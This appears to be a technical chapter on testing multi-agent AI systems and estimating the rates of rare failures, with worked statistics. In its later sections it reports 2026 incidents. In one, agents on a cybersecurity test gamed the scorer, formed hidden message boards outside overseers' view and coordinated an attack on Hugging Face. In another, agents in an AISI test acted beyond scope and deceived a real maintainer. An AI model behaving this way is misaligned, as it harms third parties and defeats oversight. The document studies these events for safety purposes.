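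*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends this kind of search from football positions to prompts that make a language model misbehave. Meta used the resulting method to help test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. The method varies the prompts given to one model, so using it on a group would also require varying messages, roles or shared files.

More recent work combines a search for variety with a failure predictor. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, studied single agents that parked a car, drove along a road or walked as a humanoid. A predictor trained on earlier episodes scores each new test without running it, and an evolutionary search, which combines and alters the best tests, looks for those that are both likely to fail and different from tests already chosen. The researchers compared this with an older search that considered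 only the likelihood of failure. They grouped the failures by the agents' recorded movements and counted the groups:

| Task | Groups of failures, older search | Groups of failures, search for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 |
| Driving | 3 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 |

These figures are medians over 50 searches. In the parking task, the new method found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). That suits engineers who want to know what can go wrong, but not those who need many examples of one fault. The driving results varied widely between searches. The counts also depend on the clustering, which can merge a one-off failure with others. The search starts from conditions in which the agent failed during training, so it relies on much the same assumption as the work at DeepMind.

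### Partners that cause failures

Engineers can also vary the other agents. *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (Kidney and Denzinger, 2006) describes an early example with rescue robots in a simulated earthquake. The tested team was two robots that students had programmed as coursework, so its behaviour was not learned. Two tester robots joined the team for 50 rounds. An evolutionary search chose the testers' actions, once to help the team rescue as many survivors as possible and once to hinder it.

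In one small world, the team scored 6 points alone, 7 with helpful testers and 2 with hostile ones. In another, it scored 8, 9 and 1. Scores should drop when testers get in the way, but the recordings also showed a fault. When a hostile tester came near, the students' robots did not try to dig out survivors they could have rescued alone. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they still had energy and time. Each search tried only ten generations of seven candidates, so a small search can be enough to find a serious problem.

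However, a partner with complete freedom can make any agent fail. Knott and colleagues point out that in Overcooked, the partner could stand at the delivery counter so that nobody could deliver soup. The score would then be zero no matter how good the tested agent was. This problem is smaller in games such as football, where an opponent is supposed to stop the other team from scoring.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, offer a reply. They allow the adversary to choose only policies that would be the best response to at least one possible partner:

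minimise the tested agent's reward over π_adv, subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π′) for some partner π′

BR(π′) is the set of policies that earn the most reward with partner π′. In one example, an adversary has an action that takes a point from both players whatever the other player does. This action is not worthwhile with any partner, so the rule excludes it. Another action works well with partners who choose B but badly with those who choose A. The rule allows it, and an agent that always chooses A can learn from the failure.

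To find such adversaries, the researchers add a second learning agent called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to do well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to play in ways that give the adversary habits that work badly with the tested agent. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the tested agent.

In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent trained by self-play earned 240 points with a copy of itself and only 4.6 with an adversary of this kind. The adversary moved around the kitchen anticlockwise, while the tested agent had learned a routine in which both players move clockwise. They kept getting in each other's way, even though the adversary did not block anything on purpose. A real partner could easily have the same habit of moving anticlockwise.

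A coin-collecting game shows why the restriction is useful. Against an unrestricted adversary, all seven tested agents scored zero, so the test could not distinguish good agents from bad ones. With restricted adversaries, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.96 against one kind of attack but 0.16 against another, which searched for partners that some other agent could work with. An agent trained to withstand such partners scored 0.85 and 0.84 respectively. The self-play agent's scores also show that doing well against one attack is weak evidence of robustness.

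The rule does not exclude all sabotage. If a partner permanently blocks the delivery counter, every policy earns nothing with it, so every policy, including sabotage, counts as a best response. Training did not produce this kind of sabotage in the reported experiments, but the definition allows it. The rule can also exclude partners that are irrational but real, such as a robot with a broken wheel. Hand-written tests with motionless or random partners are better for those cases.

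Sabotage can also make agents look more varied than they are. Some methods train pairs of agents to work well together and badly with other pairs, in the hope that each pair will find a different strategy. Lauffer and colleagues found that two such methods produced agents that scored about 220 to 240 with their own partners and no more than 2 with others. The agents scored badly with strangers because they stood in front of the plate dispenser, not because their strategies were incompatible. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures the problem in a simpler game by adding a boundary that ends the episode when an agent crosses it. The share of episodes with unfamiliar partners that end early indicates how often agents sabotage the game.

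A milder approach is to let the partner depart from its usual behaviour but to charge for each departure. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use this idea to train agents. Each agent with policy x maximises

U_τ(x) = min over q of [ U(x, q) + (1/τ) × D(q ‖ y) ]

where y is the partner's actual policy, q is the policy of an imaginary hostile partner, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A small τ keeps the imaginary partner close to the real one, and a large τ lets it do almost its worst.

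Suppose a robot's real partner blocks it in 1% of encounters and gives way in the rest, and each block lowers the score by 10 points. The imaginary partner's behaviour then depends heavily on τ: it blocks in 2.7% of encounters at τ = 0.1, 60% at τ = 0.5 and 99.6% at τ = 1. But if the real partner never blocks, the divergence is infinite for any imaginary partner that does, so the imaginary partner never blocks at any value of τ.

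Qu and colleagues report that agents trained this way cooperated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by a standard method, including in a small experiment with language models. Their results concern training, but engineers could apply the same penalty to test partners. These tests would tend to find failures that need only slightly unusual behaviour, but could not reveal failures that depend on something the usual partners never do.

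### Judging whether a failure is realistic

The objection to adversarial partners also applies to constructed states. Random placement can put football players in positions that would never arise in a match, and a failure there may not matter. Uesato and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing only among starting states that occur in ordinary use. Knott and colleagues rely on human judgment and include only situations with an obviously right response. Samvelyan and colleagues search much more freely, so someone has to check afterwards whether the positions they find could arise.

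To check how often a constructed situation arises, engineers can look for it in ordinary recordings. An exact arrangement of 20 players and a ball will never recur, so they first need to find out which features matter by varying them and testing whether the agents still fail. Suppose the invented robots jam in half of all episodes that start with a pallet across the corridor entrance, and no such pallet appears in 10,000 ordinary episodes. By the rule of three, pallets could still block the entrance in up to 3 episodes in 10,000, so this kind of jam could occur in up to 1.5 in 10,000, more often than the ordinary corridor jam.

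This limit applies only while conditions stay the same. Knott and colleagues note that deploying an agent changes the situations it meets, because people adapt to it. A warehouse may also buy robots that drive on the other side of the corridor, or start storing pallets by the entrance. Opponents can also search for a weakness, as the programs that beat KataGo did. If someone could gain from causing a failure, its rarity in past recordings is weak evidence that it will stay rare.

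## Finding out whether a single sighting was a one-off

Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 episodes from the invented warehouse and finds one corridor jam. The simplest estimate is that jams occur in 1 in 10,000 episodes, which is the true rate in this example, but the reviewer could also have seen exactly one jam if they were far rarer or far more common. To learn more, the engineers can count jams in new episodes, reconstruct the one the reviewer found, and search older records for others.

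### The rates that fit one sighting

A 95% interval for the event rate has two limits. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing any jam at all is only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.0253/10,000, or 1 in 395,000

At the upper limit, the chance of seeing no more than one jam is only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 + 10,000p(1 − p)^9,999 = 0.025, so p ≈ 5.57/10,000, or 1 in 1,800

In a warehouse that runs 1,000 episodes a day, this interval ranges from one jam every 13 months to one every two days. Ten jams in 100,000 episodes would give the same estimate of 1 in 10,000 but a much narrower interval, from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400.

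### Counting again in fresh sessions

The interval assumes that the engineers would have counted the jams in these 10,000 episodes whether or not anyone had seen one. If they started counting because somebody saw a jam in one of these episodes, their sample was certain to contain at least one.

Suppose 1,000 teams each check 10,000 sessions for a different fault, and every fault has a true rate of 1 in a million sessions. About ten teams would see their fault once. Each of those teams would estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high, with an interval that excludes the true rate. The other 990 teams would have intervals that include the true rate but no sighting to report, so someone who heard only about the sightings would get only wrong estimates.

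A single team has the same problem if it watches for anything unusual. Suppose the invented robots can misbehave in 1,000 different ways, each occurring in 1 in 10 million episodes. The team has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of these in 10,000 episodes. But if the robots circle an empty shelf in one episode, the engineers would need another 10 million episodes, on average, to see them do it again.

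The engineers should therefore estimate the rate only from new episodes, leaving out the one that prompted the count. They first write down what counts as the event and decide how many new episodes to check. Three jams in 30,000 new episodes would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with an interval from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. The original jam still proves that the event is possible, even if the new episodes contain none.

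Deciding on the number of episodes beforehand matters because stopping at the next jam also biases the estimate. If the jam comes after m episodes and the engineers estimate the rate as 1/m, an early jam produces a huge overestimate. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, such estimates would average about nine times the true value.

Old episodes can count as new only if nobody has read them and they come from the same policies. Including episodes the reviewer had already read while leaving out the one with the jam would make the rate look too low.

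### Reconstructing the event

The first step after a sighting is to save the policies, the robots' memory, the starting state and the random seeds, before anyone retrains the robots, updates the software or deletes old logs.

The engineers can then replay the episode exactly. If the robots jam again, the record is complete and the jam was not a logging error, though even a hundred identical replays count as only one observation of the jam. If the robots get through the corridor instead, the record is either wrong or missing something, such as the order in which the computer processed their moves.

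To find out how much depended on chance, the engineers restart the episode shortly before the jam with new random seeds, and repeat this from several points:

| Restart point (invented) | Chance of a jam | Expected jams in 200 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Three robots in the corridor, the fourth outside | 1.25% | 2.5 |
| All four robots in the corridor | 6.25% | 12.5 |
| Two robots stopped face to face, with another behind each | 60% | 120 |

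The large increase in the last row shows that the jam depends mostly on how the robots meet once they are inside. If the chance of a jam had been close to 100% from the start of the episode, as in the doorway game of Altmann and colleagues, the starting layout would have been the rare thing.

Next, the engineers replace one robot at a time with a robot from another training run. Removing a robot instead would also make the corridor less crowded, which might stop the jams whichever robot was removed. If the jams stop only when robot 2 is replaced, its policy is probably the cause. If they continue whichever robot is replaced, the corridor or the task is a more likely cause. Small effects are hard to detect this way. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a replacement has halved the jam rate from 6.25%, the engineers would need about 700 reruns with each version.

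The engineers can also vary the suspected precursor. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes investigations of single language models that had, for example, taken shortcuts or deliberately underperformed. Reading a model's reasoning helped in forming hypotheses, but careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to test them. It was hard to know exactly what each change altered. In the warehouse, a wider corridor gives the robots more room, but it may also shorten their trips so that they arrive at different times. The engineers could compare it with other changes that reduce crowding, such as delaying one robot or sending it by another route.

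The engineers should also search older records for the same signature, as Wang and colleagues did for the content-filter crash. Finally, they can use the saved corridor state as a regression test, repeated after every change to the system. If the jam rate were unchanged, 47 reruns would usually produce at least one jam, but the engineers would need about 480 reruns without a jam to show that the rate had fallen by a factor of ten. They should also vary the state slightly, as Knott and colleagues did in their tests.

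Several of these steps require the original agents, and several require an environment that the engineers can reset:

| Step | If the model has been withdrawn | If the environment was live |
|---|---|---|
| Save the records | Possible | Possible, except for the state of outside systems |
| Replay exactly | Impossible | Usually impossible |
| Rerun with new randomness | Impossible | Only in an imitation of the environment |
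| Replace agents or vary the precursor | Impossible | Only in an imitation of the environment |
| Search older records | Possible | Possible |
| Add a regression test | Only for other models | Only in an imitation of the environment |

A live environment will probably have changed since the event, and rerunning a harmful event there could repeat the harm.

### How one message board spread

Both obstacles applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

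Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same internal store of software packages, where they could leave text for one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on an unsanctioned message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

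The founder passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. That agent then assigned others work aimed at deceiving the program that scored the test. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. The attack grew out of this project because agents were looking for information about the scoring in Hugging Face's systems. On 11 July, after one agent gained access to data there, the share of agents on the board that joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

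The founder was important to the spread of this board, but the agents would probably have found a way to communicate without the founder. About five hours earlier, other agents in the same test had started a separate board that the founder did not know about.

An accidental rerun also suggests that the behaviour was not a coincidence. Agents were leaving one another messages in the package store by 26 June. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. In the investigators' data, the first new agent started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within 20 hours. This is only one repetition, though, and it doesn't show whether the models, the tasks or the shared store mattered most.

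### The part played by impossible tasks

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. They included these programs unintentionally because it is hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the package store and then to the board.

Impossible tasks, the precursor to a board, were therefore common, even if only a tiny share of the agents given one would ever start a board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of tasks are impossible and that 1 in 5,000 agents with such a task starts a board. A trial of 100 agents would have only a 0.7% chance of producing one, while a trial of 20,000 would have a 75% chance. Once a board exists, agents that would never have started one can join it.

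Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They kept the project going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

This explanation comes from the agents' recorded reasoning and the order of events. A direct test would run the same model with and without the impossible tasks and compare how often boards appeared. That test is not possible while the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack is unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could still run, but results from Sol might not apply to the internal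 model.

An unplanned removal of agents was too broad to show what any one of them contributed. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. Activity then fell sharply, possibly because the coordinators were gone, because there were fewer agents, or because the attack had produced little information about the scorer.

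### Incidents, agents and messages

The number of agents launched is known only as "tens of thousands". If it was 50,000, the same events give very different rates:

| What one counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Series of experiments | 1 attack in 1 series | 100%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100% |
| Agents launched | About 700 of a supposed 50,000 | 1.4% |
| Agents on the board | About 700 of 1,200 | 58% |
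| Messages and files on the afternoon of 11 July | Those related to the attack | About 60% |

A company deciding whether to repeat the experiment needs the first rate, which is almost unknown. The second rate describes how likely an agent in this series was to take part, but it doesn't predict the next series well. If the 50,000 agents had acted independently, its 95% interval would run from 1.3% to 1.5%. But hundreds joined after reading the same messages, so another series might have no attackers or several thousand.

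The message count depends on how one counts files, because agents split them into fragments. The board contained about 1.2 million entries but only some 70,000 distinct messages and files. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's own analysis, which instead counted actions and found roughly 17,600 automated ones over two and a half days.

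Copying also makes an invention look more frequent than it is. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, one agent introduced digital signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted signing keys and sent 429 signed messages. Those messages are good evidence that the practice spread, but little evidence of how often an agent would invent it.

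By contrast, agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes at least twice. One agent created the first on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first, and other agents eventually copied the idea. To estimate how often agents invent something, reviewers have to trace such histories and count only the independent inventions.

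### How the investigators checked their sample

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts are useful for studying how the attack happened, but not for estimating what share of agents joined, because the search was less likely to pick up agents that stayed out.

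To check how much was missing from the transcripts, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the author for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that had produced the message. They traced six more to a likely author or to a program that an agent had left running, and could not trace the last one.

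The investigators concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample had one miss in 100, which is itself a single sighting. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the sample alone is also consistent with coverage as low as 94.6%. Some transcripts were incomplete, and the investigators think they had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

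Checking the set against the messages is a good test of coverage because the messages came from a separate record, but it tests only whether the set includes the agents that wrote on the board. By design, the set leaves out agents that never used the board, so the investigators could not compare agents on the board with similar agents that also had impossible tasks but did not look for others. That comparison would have helped show why some agents joined.

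The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two inventions and make an independent one look like a copy.

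### Relying on AI agents to read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an attacker's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

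Language-model reviewers can overlook events, and Sol had also taken part in the attack it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out. A reviewer based on a different model would have been a useful check, although it might have made some of the same mistakes. The raw records were not fully reliable either, since agents had altered small parts of at least 96 transcripts.

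These limits matter most for behaviour that the investigators saw only once, such as the one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. They ran some searches on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and others on the full set, so the estimated rate depends on which kind found this agent. One case in 30 transcripts would give an interval from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 6, while one in the full set of 1,300 would give about 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 230. Other agents may also have refused without explaining why, or in a passage that the analysis agents missed.

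### Earlier boards and the limits of the investigation

OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May 2026 onwards. Several of its researchers told the investigators that the models involved had a general tendency to create them. The July board was therefore one case of a recurring behaviour.

It is less clear whether the attack as a whole was a one-off. A board, an attempt to cheat on a test and a coordinated attack on another company are different events, so evidence that boards recur does not establish how often such attacks happen. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. Such misbehaviour is therefore not unique to July, but a collection of incidents does not give a rate either.

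OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. The investigators therefore could not examine whether the July events were a one-off or part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence about earlier boards comes from OpenAI's own statements.

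Critics argue this was too narrow for an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, could remove non-public information before publication, and controlled the investigators' access to any later incident. Some say the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not study the earlier records of how agents began to cooperate.

Wijk and colleagues reply to some of this in the document itself. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI also invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

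This is a reasonable defence of their account of the days they studied, which the second set of transcripts made much more complete, but it does not make up for the missing evidence about causes. Shortly before the investigation, METR itself had argued that outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data. It also favoured experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The investigators had transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, but could not do any of this with the main model. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

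### Ten runs out of 122

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a smaller incident in August 2026, for which the number of runs is known. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. Agents acted outside the test's scope in 10 of these runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%).

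AISI counted the runs because its monitoring had detected unusual network traffic, so the sample was again certain to contain an event. This has only a small effect on the estimate here. If a single run triggered the detection, excluding it lowers the rate from 10 of 122 (8.2%) to 9 of 121 (7.4%). If that had been the only affected run, excluding it would have lowered the estimate to zero.

The rate applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Agents with normal safeguards and clear instructions might behave differently.

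The rate also combines different models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the test covered seven models, and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from runs of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the runs had been divided equally, each model would have had about 17 runs. A model with no unsanctioned actions in 17 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%, so the test would not show that it was safe.

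The 10 runs include any unsanctioned action online, whether or not agents communicated, so 8.2% is not a rate for joint behaviour either. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. To estimate how often that happens, one would need to count separately the runs in which agents communicated. If agents in different runs could reach one another, the 122 runs would not be independent and the interval would be too narrow.

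If the event is defined more narrowly, there may be only one sighting, and its rate is again uncertain. AISI described one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 as its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The person, a software project maintainer, rejected the agent's code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. If that was the only such sequence in the 122 runs, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 runs to 1 in 22.
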